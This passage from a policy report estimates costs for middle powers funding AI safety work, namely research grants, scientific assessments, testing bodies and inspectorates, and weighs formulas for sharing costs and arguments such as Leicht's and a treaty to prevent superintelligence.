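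Ottawa first said it would back LawZero in February 2026, when the laboratory couldn't yet say how much money it wanted, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. Seven months later, the amount had been announced. The Alignment Project took about the same time to go from launch to awarding 60 grants.

#### One large bet or many small ones

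C$300 million is about £160 million, six times the Alignment Project's first round. It would pay for roughly 360 average-sized grants.

If each of those grants independently had a 1% chance of producing an important advance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97%, which is higher than any single laboratory could offer. The real figure would be lower, because researchers in one field can all be wrong about the same assumptions, and because the 360th-best application is weaker than the 60th.

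But some research can't be divided into £450,000 projects. Training a large model of a new type takes engineers working together for years on the same computers. If Bengio is right that safe AI needs a different design from the start, 360 small teams could each publish good papers without anyone building such a system. A government convinced by this argument has a reason to concentrate its money, but it should expect that the most likely result is partial success or none.

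C$300 million is under 2% of what Anthropic spent on its operations last year. LawZero can't match the leading models with that, but it has a better chance of building a smaller system that checks them.

#### Safety research or sovereign AI?

Ministers relied heavily on industrial arguments when they announced the deal. Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, spoke of "strengthening Canada's sovereign AI capacity", and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, mentioned good jobs. Bengio also said the money would improve both countries' technological sovereignty.

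This language probably helped to get the money, but it leaves unclear how much of the result other countries will be able to use. The C$300 million pays for a public good if LawZero publishes its methods, but most of it should be counted as spending on sovereign AI if LawZero keeps them as a national asset. Analysts can't tell which applies until the governments publish the agreement.

Independence is a second difficulty. LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reported that it had raised a little over $35 million from donors before the deal. If Canada and Germany pay in full, they will have provided about six-sevenths of all the money it has raised.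 Either government could then leave the laboratory short of money by delaying a payment.

A third government that wanted to join should ask for terms on at least these points:

- **Payment:** a schedule with technical milestones, and an outside reviewer who judges whether LawZero has met them.
- **Publication:** openness by default, with a defined exception for results that would help attackers.
- **Testing:** access for the safety institutes of every country that pays, before LawZero releases a system.
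- **Closure:** an agreed owner for the code and computers if the laboratory shuts down or changes its purpose.

### Scientific assessments

An assessment costs far less than a laboratory, mainly because most of its experts work for free. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, began at the Bletchley summit in 2023. More than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. Britain provides the secretariat, so British taxpayers pay most of the direct cost. An interim edition came out in May 2024, about six months after the summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

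Employing fifteen full-time writers and organisers for the report would cost £2.25 million a year, at £150,000 each including overheads. Travel, editing and translation might bring the total to £3 million ($4 million). If 100 outside experts each give ten days, their employers donate 1,000 working days, worth £600,000 at £600 a day. Even with twice the paid staff, the report would cost less than a tenth of AISI's budget under the existing four-year plan.

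The arrangement depends heavily on one host. If the British government lost interest, the report would need a new secretariat within months. A middle power with $1 million a year could reduce that risk by paying a quarter of the cost and placing its own staff in the team. Those staff would return knowing the evidence well, and a ministry without a large institute badly needs such people.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly separately created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. UN staff support both, and voluntary contributions help pay for them. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it is unlikely to contribute extra money.

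A similar estimate puts the UN programme at a similar price, about $6 million a year. Fifteen staff at $250,000 each cost $3.75 million, and two meetings a year for 40 members add perhaps $400,000. Running the dialogue and paying for delegates from poorer countries to travel might take another $2 million. UN member states often pay late, so a small programme without its own reserve can lose staff in a year when payments are delayed.

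Some duplication between the report and the panel is tolerable at about $10 million a year for the two, because they reach different audiences. Both cover much of the same research, but the report is quicker and more technical, while governments that had no part in the Bletchley process take the panel's findings seriously.

A government that funds the International AI Safety Report, LawZero and the Alignment Project has diversified less than it may think, because Yoshua Bengio has a role in all three. He chairs the report, founded LawZero and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. This overlap is unsurprising, since he is among the most cited scientists in the field.

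### Pricing an oversight body

People who propose an international body for AI usually compare it to one of three existing organisations, whose budgets differ by a factor of more than 100. The figures are rounded and are for the mid-2020s.

| Organisation | What it does | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assesses published research | About CHF 10m ($12m) |
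| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear material, promotes safety and civil use | A little over €400m (nearly $500m), plus voluntary funds |
| CERN | Runs a shared particle physics laboratory | About CHF 1.2bn ($1.5bn) |

The IPCC is the closest comparison for a scientific assessment of AI. Its budget is small because hundreds of authors work unpaid and several governments separately fund the teams that support them. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, which is too slow for frontier AI. The IPCC also relies on published studies, whereas companies hold much of the best evidence about AI models. An AI panel that reported every few months and negotiated for company data would need more paid staff per report than the IPCC has.

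Støre chose the IAEA as his comparison. Well over a third of its regular budget pays for verification, and the rest goes to safety, technical help and administration, so an AI inspectorate would not need the whole $500 million. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The large data centres needed to train one, however, are much harder to hide.

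The nuclear inspection model fits AI less well politically than technically. The five nuclear powers recognised by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty accept inspections at only some of their civilian sites. An AI agency built the same way would be affordable but nearly pointless, because it would inspect countries that have no frontier models and leave out the United States and China, where most of the risk arises.

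CERN shows that European states can share an expensive laboratory for 70 years. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Members could easily accept these terms because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value. Members of an AI laboratory would be tempted to keep the best results for themselves. The laboratory's equipment would also become outdated faster, since AI chips fall behind within a few years while an accelerator can serve for decades. CERN's budget is only about an eighth of Anthropic's operating expenses last year.

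Estimating the cost task by task gives a more useful number. AISI's existing plan of £60 million ($80 million) a year supports more than 100 technical staff who test models. Suppose an international body had a testing team of that size, also at $80 million a year. Inspecting 50 large data centres at $500,000 each would add $25 million, and lawyers, security and administration might add $15 million. The total would be about $120 million a year, a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget.

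That estimate assumes that companies open their models and that host governments let inspectors in. Without that access, the $120 million would pay for well-qualified staff who could not carry out inspections. Setting up an agency also takes time. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and its statute did not take effect until July 1957, even though both superpowers took part.

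A government that likes the idea can start by funding the preparation. For $2 million, ten researchers at $200,000 each could spend a year working out what inspectors would measure and how a developer could prove a claim without revealing its model. The results would be useful even without a treaty. Governments have funded much larger preparations for the nuclear test ban treaty, which is still not in force. The organisation preparing for it has run a worldwide detection network for decades on about $130 million a year. But the United States has paid a large share of that budget, and it might not do so for AI.

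### Money from the companies being tested

OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's total and half of its growth between July 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also funders. AISI, which runs the fund, tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Accepting money from companies lets a government fund more research. At £450,000 each, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. Companies can also provide computing and access to models, which the researchers would struggle to get elsewhere. If a government refuses on principle, taxpayers have to pay for everything, yet it seems fair that the firms should contribute to making the technology safe, since they profit from it.

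The risks depend on what the money pays for. A grant to a university mathematician has little bearing on whether AISI reports a fault in an OpenAI model. The danger would be greater if a company paid the salaries of the people who test its products, or if an institute came to rely on a company for much of its computing, as the biosecurity lab will. An evaluator in that position may soften a finding without being asked, because everyone there knows the company could withdraw its support.

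Influence over the choice of topics is harder to see. If researchers across the field learn which subjects a company funds, the company doesn't need to reject proposals. Researchers might write fewer on, say, whether firms should stop training certain models, and more on making existing models behave well.

#### Safeguards in use

The Alignment Project has several protections against influence from its funders. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, administers OpenAI's $7.5 million grant, and AISI selects projects through its existing process, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says its funding does not "influence the existing process". The fund also has an outside advisory board and pools money from many sources, so no researcher depends on a single company.

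OpenAI is a donor vouching for its own restraint, so its assurance would be stronger if AISI published the rules, including who must withdraw from decisions that affect their employer. Conflicts of interest can also arise without funding. The board includes a research scientist from Google DeepMind, whose models AISI tests, although Google is not among the listed funders.

The board may also face conflicts of interest that don't involve companies. Griffin lists LawZero's Scientist AI among the funded projects, though this has not been officially confirmed, and advisers may have no say over individual grants. If Griffin is right, the public should be able to see that Bengio took no part in the decision to fund it. Such overlaps are common in small research fields, and the usual remedy is to record them.

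Other industries have gone further. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has studied vehicle pollution since 1980 with roughly equal money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers, so neither side controls its research. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that confirmed a link between fine particles and deaths that industry groups had disputed.

Compulsory fees are another model. The US Food and Drug Administration gets nearly half of its budget from the companies it regulates. The law sets the fees, so a firm can't withhold payment after a decision it dislikes. Critics still argue that the fees push the agency to approve drugs faster. A similar levy on AI companies would prevent them from threatening to withdraw funding, but a middle power can only impose one on companies that do business in its territory. The US government may also oppose the levy, as it opposed the digital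 services tax that Canada abandoned.

A government that wants company money now could cap any one company's share, perhaps at 20%, which OpenAI's contribution slightly exceeds. It could also require payment in advance for the whole grant period, so that no company can withhold money after an awkward result. Most importantly, it should pay for model testing entirely from public funds. Replacing OpenAI's £5.6 million would take about 9% of AISI's planned yearly budget, which is a real cost but one a government could afford if the partnership became a problem.

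### Matching the vehicle to the budget

With $1 million a year, a government should fund work where a small sum makes a difference. Paying for a quarter of an assessment's secretariat would do more than contributing 3% of a research fund, unless the fund has strong applicants waiting. With $10 million, the obvious choice is to help fill the gap left by the Alignment Project's second round. That would cover more than a quarter of a round the size of the first, which is enough to bargain for a fixed schedule and a say in the rules.

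At $100 million, there are too few organisations that can spend the money well. A new institute can't hire 100 specialists in its first year, and a treaty body would take longer. Splitting the money between a research fund, a testing centre and one larger bet would limit the damage if any of them failed. Middle powers can also share the cost.

| Yearly budget | Best first choice | What it could buy | Main risk |
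|---|---|---|---|
| About $1m | Scientific assessment, plus an exchange between institutes | A quarter of a secretariat costing $4m, or four to five specialists | The work depends on a host that may stop paying |
| About $10m | Joint research fund | About 16 grants of $600,000, or ten grants and $4m for an assessment | Rounds stop after the first, and researchers leave the field |
| About $100m | A shared portfolio | $40m for grants, $40m for testing and $20m for one laboratory or for preparing an oversight body | Money arrives faster than staff, or companies refuse access |

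## Dividing the cost between countries

Ten middle powers that want a shared testing body must agree on how much each will pay, and each has reason to hope the others will pay more. Economists have studied this kind of bargain since the 1960s, mostly in military alliances and the United Nations.

### Why allies together spend too little

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) tried to explain why small NATO members spent a smaller share of their income on defence than the United States did, although many were much closer to the Soviet Union. In their model, a country keeps adding to the common defence until one more unit is worth only as much to that country as it costs, ignoring what the unit is worth to its allies. If V₁ and V₂ are the values that two countries put on one more unit and C is its cost, each country that pays stops when its own V equals C, but the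 pair would do best to continue until V₁ + V₂ = C. Because each extra unit is worth less than the one before, countries that decide separately stop too early.

Suppose that a testing team costs $10 million a year and that two countries, which the paper calls Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, both benefit from every team. Big is twice the size and values each team twice as much. These invented figures give the value of each extra team in millions of dollars a year:

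| Team | Value to Big | Value to Little | Value to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| 2nd | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 4th | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 5th | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Big would pay for three teams on its own, because each costs $10 million and the third is worth $12 million to it, but the fourth only $8 million. Little would pay for one team if it were alone, but once Big has paid for three, another is worth only $4 million to Little, so it pays for none. Big pays the whole $30 million but gets only two-thirds of the benefit. Nobody funds the fourth team, although it would be worth $12 million to the two countries together, which is more than it would cost.

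Olson and Zeckhauser thought it pointless to lecture small countries about fairness, since small countries follow their interests just as large ones do. They recommended that members split the cost of each extra unit in the same proportions as its benefits. If Big pays two-thirds of the cost of the fourth team, it spends $6.7 million for a benefit worth $8 million, and Little spends $3.3 million for a benefit worth $4 million. Both countries gain from the fourth team, and neither wants to add a fifth.

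If Big asks Little to pay a third of the cost of all four teams, Little's share is $13.3 million, and Little would do better to refuse and benefit from the three teams Big will fund anyway. An advocate in a small country will probably find it easier to ask for a share of the cost of an expansion than for a share of what a larger country already pays.

NATO offered a good test because it used both methods. Each member paid for its own forces, and in 1960 the United States spent about 10% of its national income on them while Norway spent under 5%. The members split the cost of shared pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages, and Norway paid about seven times as much for these as the United States did, relative to national income. Olson and Zeckhauser found the same pattern across fourteen members, though they acknowledged that the facilities were all in continental Europe and that the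 host countries eventually owned them.

In this theory, a country's size matters only because larger countries usually value the result more. Britain has a smaller economy than Germany or Japan but seems to have the best-funded AI safety institute. Its existing plan comes to about $19 a year per million dollars of GDP, compared with a little over $2 in Australia. Private benefits may explain some of the gap. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later versions of the theory, including a "joint product" model in which the same spending produces both shared benefits and benefits that only the country that pays receives. This model fits an AI safety institute better than the original because Britain keeps the trained staff and the early warnings.

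### Which tasks depend on everyone

The example of the two countries assumes that only the number of teams matters, which is true of only some safety work. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest contributor, because the disease could spread again from the last country that had it. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the single best effort, since one success protects everybody.

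AI safety tasks fall into all three groups:

| The result depends on | AI safety tasks | Sensible way to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Grants for many research projects, testing many models | All members pay by a formula |
| The weakest contributor | Securing model files against theft, inspecting data centres, reporting incidents | Richer members help those that can't manage alone |
| The single best effort | A new testing method, free testing software, a scientific assessment | One country hosts and others add money |

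Some of these placements are debatable. Alignment research is listed in the first row as grants for many projects, but it would belong in the last row if it turned out to need a single breakthrough of the kind LawZero hopes for.

Inspection is the hardest task for middle powers. A developer can avoid a rule on testing before release by moving to a country that doesn't enforce it. Middle powers can solve this with money if the country lacks inspectors, but not if it refuses inspection, as the United States and China may.

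Work that depends on the single best effort is easier to start, because a government that gains enough from it will do it alone. Britain built the Inspect testing software without waiting for a treaty. Its partners can use the software for free with little harm to anyone, though a British chancellor could eventually object that they don't help pay for it.

### The formulas in use

Equal shares are the simplest formula and work for a small group of countries with similar wealth. Canada and Germany split their LawZero investment equally, although Germany's economy is more than twice the size of Canada's. In a larger group, equal shares either exclude small states or limit the budget by holding every country's contribution to what the smallest can afford.

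Every three years, the United Nations sets the percentage of its regular budget that each member pays. It starts from the country's share of world income, averaged over several years, and reduces the figure for countries with low income per head or heavy foreign debt. Other members make up the difference. No country pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%, which is $34,500 of the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) puts the US share at 22%, China's at 20% and Japan's at 6.9%.

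The scale can charge large, poorer countries less than their share of the world economy. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that India paid $35.18 million for the year, about 1% of the regular budget, while its economy is about 3% of the world's. Japan pays about twice its current share of world GDP, partly because the averages include years when the yen was stronger. Japan would have good reason to prefer a formula based on this year's GDP.

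CERN also charges members according to their national income, averaged over recent years. Unlike the UN, it has no standing discount for poorer members, although its council can reduce a bill in special circumstances. This works for a group of mostly rich European states. Countries that can't or don't want to pay the full rate can become associate members, which pay less and have no vote in the council.

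Voluntary pledges let each government choose its own amount. They need no treaty, and they let a small state take part cheaply, as Canada did with its C$1 million for the Alignment Project. They are also the easiest payments to stop. The UN uses both voluntary pledges and compulsory dues. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* reports that members are paying their dues late or not at all, while the United States and other donors are cutting the voluntary money that supports agencies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization.

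### Unpaid UN dues

An assessed contribution is a legal obligation, but the UN can't force anyone to pay it. The main penalty is that a country two years behind on its payments can lose its vote in the General Assembly. According to India's statement to the UN budget committee, members owed the regular budget $1.46 billion at the end of September 2026, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier. They owed another $4.1 billion for peacekeeping.

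Most members pay their regular dues in full. Business Standard reports that 141 had done so by that date, five more than the year before. The United States owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget, about 90% of the total owed to it, and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping. Small debtors add little to the total. At the end of September 2025, 51 of the 57 countries in debt owed less than $100 million combined, according to a breakdown the United Nations published in October.

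The UN charges the United States 26.15% of peacekeeping costs, but Congress capped the American share at 25% in 1994, and Legis1 reports that the gap has added to American arrears. Founders of an AI body should therefore find out what share each legislature will accept before they set the percentages.

Late payment does damage even when the money eventually comes. On 30 April 2026, unpaid regular dues stood at about $2.8 billion, and a senior official warned that the UN had enough cash only until the middle of August, according to the United Nations. In September, the United States paid $725 million and China paid $641 million. If a testing body with a $100 million annual budget got half its money in January and the rest in October, it would run out at the end of June and need a $25 million reserve to keep paying its staff until October.

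These debts don't fit the alliance model very well. Olson and Zeckhauser predicted that larger countries would meet their UN quotas more fully, and 1961 data for 97 members supported this. Now the United States, the largest contributor, is by far the largest debtor. The model can account for this if the current American government places little value on the UN, which is plausible since it is leaving more than 30 UN bodies. But in that case GDP is a poor predictor of who will pay, and a treasury should also look at each country's payment record.

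### A $100 million body with ten members

Suppose ten countries fund a testing and verification body that costs $100 million a year. The International Monetary Fund's GDP estimates for 2026 give these bills, in millions of dollars:

| Country | GDP ($ trillion) | Bill by GDP | Equal shares | Bill by GDP without Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.47 | 21.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Japan | 4.34 | 16.7 | 10 | 21.2 |
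| United Kingdom | 4.27 | 16.4 | 10 | 20.8 |
| France | 3.55 | 13.7 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Canada | 2.49 | 9.6 | 10 | 12.2 |
| South Korea | 2.25 | 8.7 | 10 | 11.0 |
| Australia | 2.11 | 8.1 | 10 | 10.3 |
| Singapore | 0.67 | 2.6 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Norway | 0.65 | 2.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Kenya | 0.15 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.7 |

The choice of formula barely matters to Canada, which pays about $10 million either way. Under equal shares, Germany saves $11 million a year, while Norway pays four times as much and Kenya seventeen times as much. Norway could easily afford the increase, but Kenya would probably not join.

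If countries split the cost by GDP and Germany leaves while the budget stays the same, every other country's bill rises by 27%. Japan would owe another $4.5 million a year for the same service. If Japan then left too, Britain's bill would reach $26.4 million, $10 million more than it first agreed to. Equal shares would rise less when a large country leaves, from $10 million to $11.1 million for each of the other nine.

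The remaining members could cut the budget instead. Without Germany's $21.1 million, the body would lose most of a programme that inspects fifty data centres at $500,000 each. It would keep about 79% of its money, but a verification system that has stopped most of its inspections is worth much less than 79% of a complete one.

### Ways to hold the group together

**Matching pledges** make each contribution buy more. If Canada promises to match new money from other members up to $5 million, an extra dollar from Australia pays for two dollars of testing. Olson and Zeckhauser cite a proposal by the economist Thomas Schelling that goes further, fixing every country's percentage and leaving the total open. Under the GDP formula, each dollar that Norway agreed to add would then raise the total by about $40. Both arrangements leave treasuries unsure how much they will spend. Canada has to set aside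 $5 million that it may not spend before the financial year ends, and Norway's bill depends on how large a budget the group approves.

**A minimum participation rule** means no country pays until enough countries have joined. It reassures a finance minister who fears paying while others wait. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites climate experiments in which players had to invest together to avoid a disaster. Even among players who wanted to cooperate, cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the danger point was or what would happen beyond it. Nobody knows the danger point for AI, but a treaty can state how much money it needs before it starts.

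The rule also gives large countries a veto. If members with 80% of the group's GDP have to join, Germany alone can block the body. At 75% it can't, but any two of the four largest economies can do so together. The nuclear test ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and it still hasn't done so thirty years after it opened for signature.

A minimum helps a body start but doesn't stop members from leaving. Mengesha suggests that organisations post bonds that they lose if they fail to carry out their declared plans for an AI crisis. Members of a testing body could similarly deposit a year's dues, which they would lose if they left without notice. This would give the others a year to adjust, but it would also double Germany's first-year payment to $42 million.

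**In-kind shares** suit countries with more expertise than spare cash. Norway could cover its $2.5 million by sending about twelve specialists at $200,000 each, but the body would have to use them even if it would have hired others. Britain could also offer work that AISI already does. AISI's planned budget is nearly five times Britain's bill, so under a careless rule Britain could join without spending any new money. It would be safer to accept only contributions that the body would otherwise have bought, and to limit them to about a third of each bill.

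**Reserved access** gives paying members benefits that others don't get. They might choose which models the body tests first, send their own staff to work there, or read confidential results. Olson and Zeckhauser expected such private benefits to raise contributions, and argued that allies with some rival interests may contribute more than allies in full agreement. But if the body finds that a model can break into hospital computers and tells only its members, hospitals elsewhere stay exposed. Attackers could then use those systems against the members too. It makes more sense to reserve services and staff posts for paying members and share urgent warnings with everyone.

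Small countries can also join as a group. The eight Nordic and Baltic states have a combined GDP of about $2.49 trillion, almost equal to Canada's. If they shared a seat, they would count for as much as Canada in negotiations, and each would find it harder to assume that its payment made no difference. They would first have to agree on what to do with the seat, and then on how to divide the bill.

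### Can poorer states afford to join?

If each country paid an equal share of $10 million, Kenya's contribution would be 36 times Germany's relative to GDP. Critics can fairly object that rich countries invite poorer ones to make a body look global, then expect them to contribute money and staff they need at home. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the China-based World Internet Conference, argues that unequal development and governance capacity already obstruct cooperation on AI.

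A better formula solves only part of the problem. Kenya's share based on GDP is about $580,000. If it also employed four specialists at $75,000 each and spent $100,000 on travel, taking part would cost another $400,000. Those specialists might otherwise have been protecting Kenya's banks or tax system.

These costs would be very small for the other members. Waiving Kenya's fee would add about $120,000 to Germany's bill. A $2 million fund for training and travel would take 2% of the budget. It should come out of compulsory dues, because governments tend to cut voluntary funds for poorer delegates when they cut aid. Covering these costs also benefits richer members directly where a task depends on the weakest contributor. For example, if a country can't detect or report an incident involving an AI agent, its neighbours get no warning.

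The UN's finances also do not suggest that poorer states are the main risk to a shared budget. Speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, Uruguay complained that one member accounts for a disproportionate share of unpaid dues "despite having the capacity to pay". In October 2025, when the United States owed $1.5 billion, the UN listed Botswana among the countries that had just paid in full.

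If some countries can join for free, the members must also decide how much say those countries get. If votes are proportional to contributions, Germany, Japan, Britain and France together have two-thirds of them and Kenya has almost none. If each country has one vote, the six smallest contributors could approve a budget even though the four largest would pay two-thirds of it. The members could use one vote per country for testing standards and require a second majority, weighted by contributions, for the budget. Kenya would then have an equal say on those standards, and the largest contributors would have less reason to leave.

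Some governments will still decline to contribute, perhaps because they consider lost jobs or foreign control of their data more urgent than model testing. They can use whatever methods the body publishes. Reserving access for contributors means that countries that stay out lose more, so a body that does this should exempt countries that would have paid little or nothing anyway.

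## Making the case: national interest or global benefit

A finance minister asked to fund Canada's share of a ten-country testing body will ask what Canadians get for the money. An advocate can answer that the body protects Canadians, or that it protects everyone. People who write about middle powers disagree about which answer is true and which one persuades governments. Some think Canada should spend the money at home instead.

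### Spend the money at home

Anton Leicht's January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the fullest case for focusing at home. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, takes advanced AI seriously and writes for people who share his worries about it, but he criticizes their strategy. They assume that the worst risks come from developing frontier models in the United States and China, so they try to use middle powers to influence those two countries through domestic regulation, lobbying and treaties.

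Leicht thinks rules aimed at foreign AI companies give middle powers too little leverage. His main example is the EU's AI Act, which the EU has been slow to enforce. He concedes that its safety rules for general-purpose models are better than the rest of the law, but he expects any developer that finds them burdensome to ask the US government to intervene. He is just as doubtful about the campaign for "red lines" on AI at the United Nations, which he suspects most powerful decision-makers have never heard of. He thinks rules for foreign companies worked best when few politicians were watching and mid-level officials could settle the details. That period ended when governments on both sides of the Atlantic began to treat AI as a strategic matter.

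He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety measures as "European-style", and ministers in middle powers come to see safety advocates as people who want to spend the nation's resources on everyone else. He writes that these governments are "strategically and fiscally overextended" and have "no spare resources to invest in global missions".

Leicht would rather see advocates help with problems their governments already have. Criminals and terrorists will target rich populations whose governments prepared late, so those governments need defences against misuse. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, a middle power can't simply tax the companies and redistribute the money, as Washington could. A country that AI has badly damaged might attack a neighbour, or cut off its part of the chip supply chain to stop the technology, which he calls "economically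 suicidal" but not unthinkable.

Leicht's argument covers less of the safety budget than the line about spare resources suggests, because he is attacking attempts to constrain foreign developers. He would presumably accept tests of whether a model can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, since a government has to know the threat before it buys defences. His argument clearly rules out preparing an international inspectorate. Alignment research is harder to classify, because it helps a middle power only if foreign developers use the results, but it doesn't force them to do anything.

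Taken literally, the claim about resources is wrong, at least for a cabinet like Canada's, which approved C$142 billion of new measures in one budget. Leicht's own later proposal also implies that governments have resources to spare. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global problems, he argued that most countries will by default bear the risks of AI and miss the benefits. He wants allied democracies to build their own frontier models, which his interviewer, Reed, said would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or roughly 0.5% of the combined GDP of the ten countries in the testing-body example, and 1,250 times that body's annual budget.

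So the January claim is better read as a prediction about what ministers will agree to fund, which is much harder to refute. Leicht knows that some advocates regard preventing human extinction as every country's first national priority, but he answers in a footnote that "no one's gotten very far in selling it".

One response is that national interest and global benefit can't be separated. In an online discussion of the essay *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, Oladimeji gave the example of Nigeria. An official there who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations. The same knowledge serves both goals, but the official still has to divide their time between work at home and negotiations abroad.

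Franklin (2026) disagrees with Leicht about the politics. China had good reason to distrust countries that followed Washington on nearly everything, so the rift between the United States and Europe may make China more willing to listen to Europeans. Europe and China could then agree on procedures for AI incidents, and a later American administration might join rules that most other countries had accepted. Franklin admits to relying on "a heavy dose of hope". Still, sending a few diplomats costs very little, and a government can try this without first deciding whether Leicht is right.

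### Stop superintelligence before anyone builds it

ControlAI and Conjecture, two AI safety organisations, also start from the weakness of middle powers, but they conclude that preventing superintelligence is in the national interest of almost every middle power rather than a global mission to subsidise. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically useful field. A country that can't compete to build it can side with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, which the two organisations call the "Vassal's Wager". They argue that if the superpower loses control of its system, its allies share the catastrophe without having had any say in the precautions. If the superpower keeps control, it may no longer need allies.

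They propose a binding treaty that would work roughly as follows:

1. Countries sign, but the treaty takes effect only when its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
3. If a country outside the treaty pursues dangerous research, all members raise the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to full economic isolation.
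4. In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. As membership grows, each superpower finds that staying out costs more than joining, and accepts inspection.

The ten countries in the testing-body example have about a fifth of world GDP, so they would just about meet the economic condition. The population threshold is harder to reach, because they have only about 540 million people, less than 7% of the world's population. To get to 20%, they would need to add India, or Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh together. ECFR cites India's light-touch approach as a sign that most middle powers currently have little interest in AI governance.

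Leicht praises the plan as "admirably honest" because he thinks it correctly shows how much pressure it would take to change what the superpowers do. He also thinks no government would accept it. Members could not back out halfway, and any of them could gain a great deal by defecting. The costs would be far larger than anything in a ministry's AI budget. If American retaliation took 1% off Canada's GDP, the loss would be about $25 billion a year, or 250 times the whole cost of the testing body.

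Neither organisation seems to have answered Leicht in public. One of the plan's authors did respond online to a related objection, that Washington could pressure members one at a time until some left. The author called it a good point that the first version hadn't dealt with, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. The author also said the plan depends on leaders so convinced of the danger that they believe even the best outcome would effectively dismantle their own state. Few serving ministers have said anything close to that.

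*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a rival design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the United States and China as essential parties because most frontier development happens there and would continue if only cautious countries stopped. ControlAI and Conjecture would borrow MIRI's verification articles and add pressure to get the two superpowers to sign. MIRI also argues that an incomplete coalition could work if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

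Middle powers hold part of the AI hardware supply chain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists the lithography systems, memory chips and wafers that American companies buy from Europe, Japan and South Korea. It advises against using them as leverage, because that would provoke the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

The same reasoning may support a gentler approach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies game theory to the common assumption that a pause is against a state's self-interest, and argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium. If so, the superpowers' beliefs about the risk matter a great deal, and a middle power could help more by paying for credible evidence than by joining an embargo. Scientific assessments and model tests are the obvious options, and both are affordable. However, a government in a race might not trust evidence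 in favour of stopping.

### Pool money for shared capability

Other writers ask governments for far more money but promise them something they can own. ECFR wants the EU to start a club of middle powers for joint AI research and shared computing. Members would pay to use the EU's planned AI Gigafactories (very large computing centres) and would open their own facilities to Europeans in return.

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool the things that need scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each keeps control over how it uses AI at home. The plan would focus on robots and industrial systems for hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls the machine as well as what it costs. Each country's access would depend on what it contributes. The largest spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member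 could block them.

Much of the money could come from purchases governments already make. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the EU's tender for gigafactories offers up to €10 billion of public money. RUSI's guest commentary *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* proposes a smaller plan, in which Britain and Canada would form a partnership to buy, test and deploy AI systems together. It calls safety "the tracks" on which adoption moves, and suggests that Canada draw on AISI's expertise instead of duplicating it.

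These writers expect capability to bring influence, because a country with alternatives is harder to threaten. A good recent example of the danger came in June 2026, when, according to Brookings, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody until the US government lifted the controls, and foreign governments had no vote in the matter.

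These plans are attractive to people seeking money for AI safety because they are large. If the EU set aside 1% of the €10 billion for testing and safety research, that €100 million would be more than AISI receives in a year under its existing four-year plan. Brookings already lists testing among the things to pool, so the request would fit the plan.

But most of the money would buy computing power, and ECFR says the club should begin with development and leave governance for later. A successful club might also add another competitor to the race. Leicht thinks this is a bad reason to oppose European models, but it will matter a lot to anyone who believes that racing is the main danger. Building a good product is also different from influencing other developers. Brookings cites Airbus as proof that European countries can build a world-class company together, but becoming a rival to Boeing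 isn't the same as having a say in how Boeing builds aircraft.
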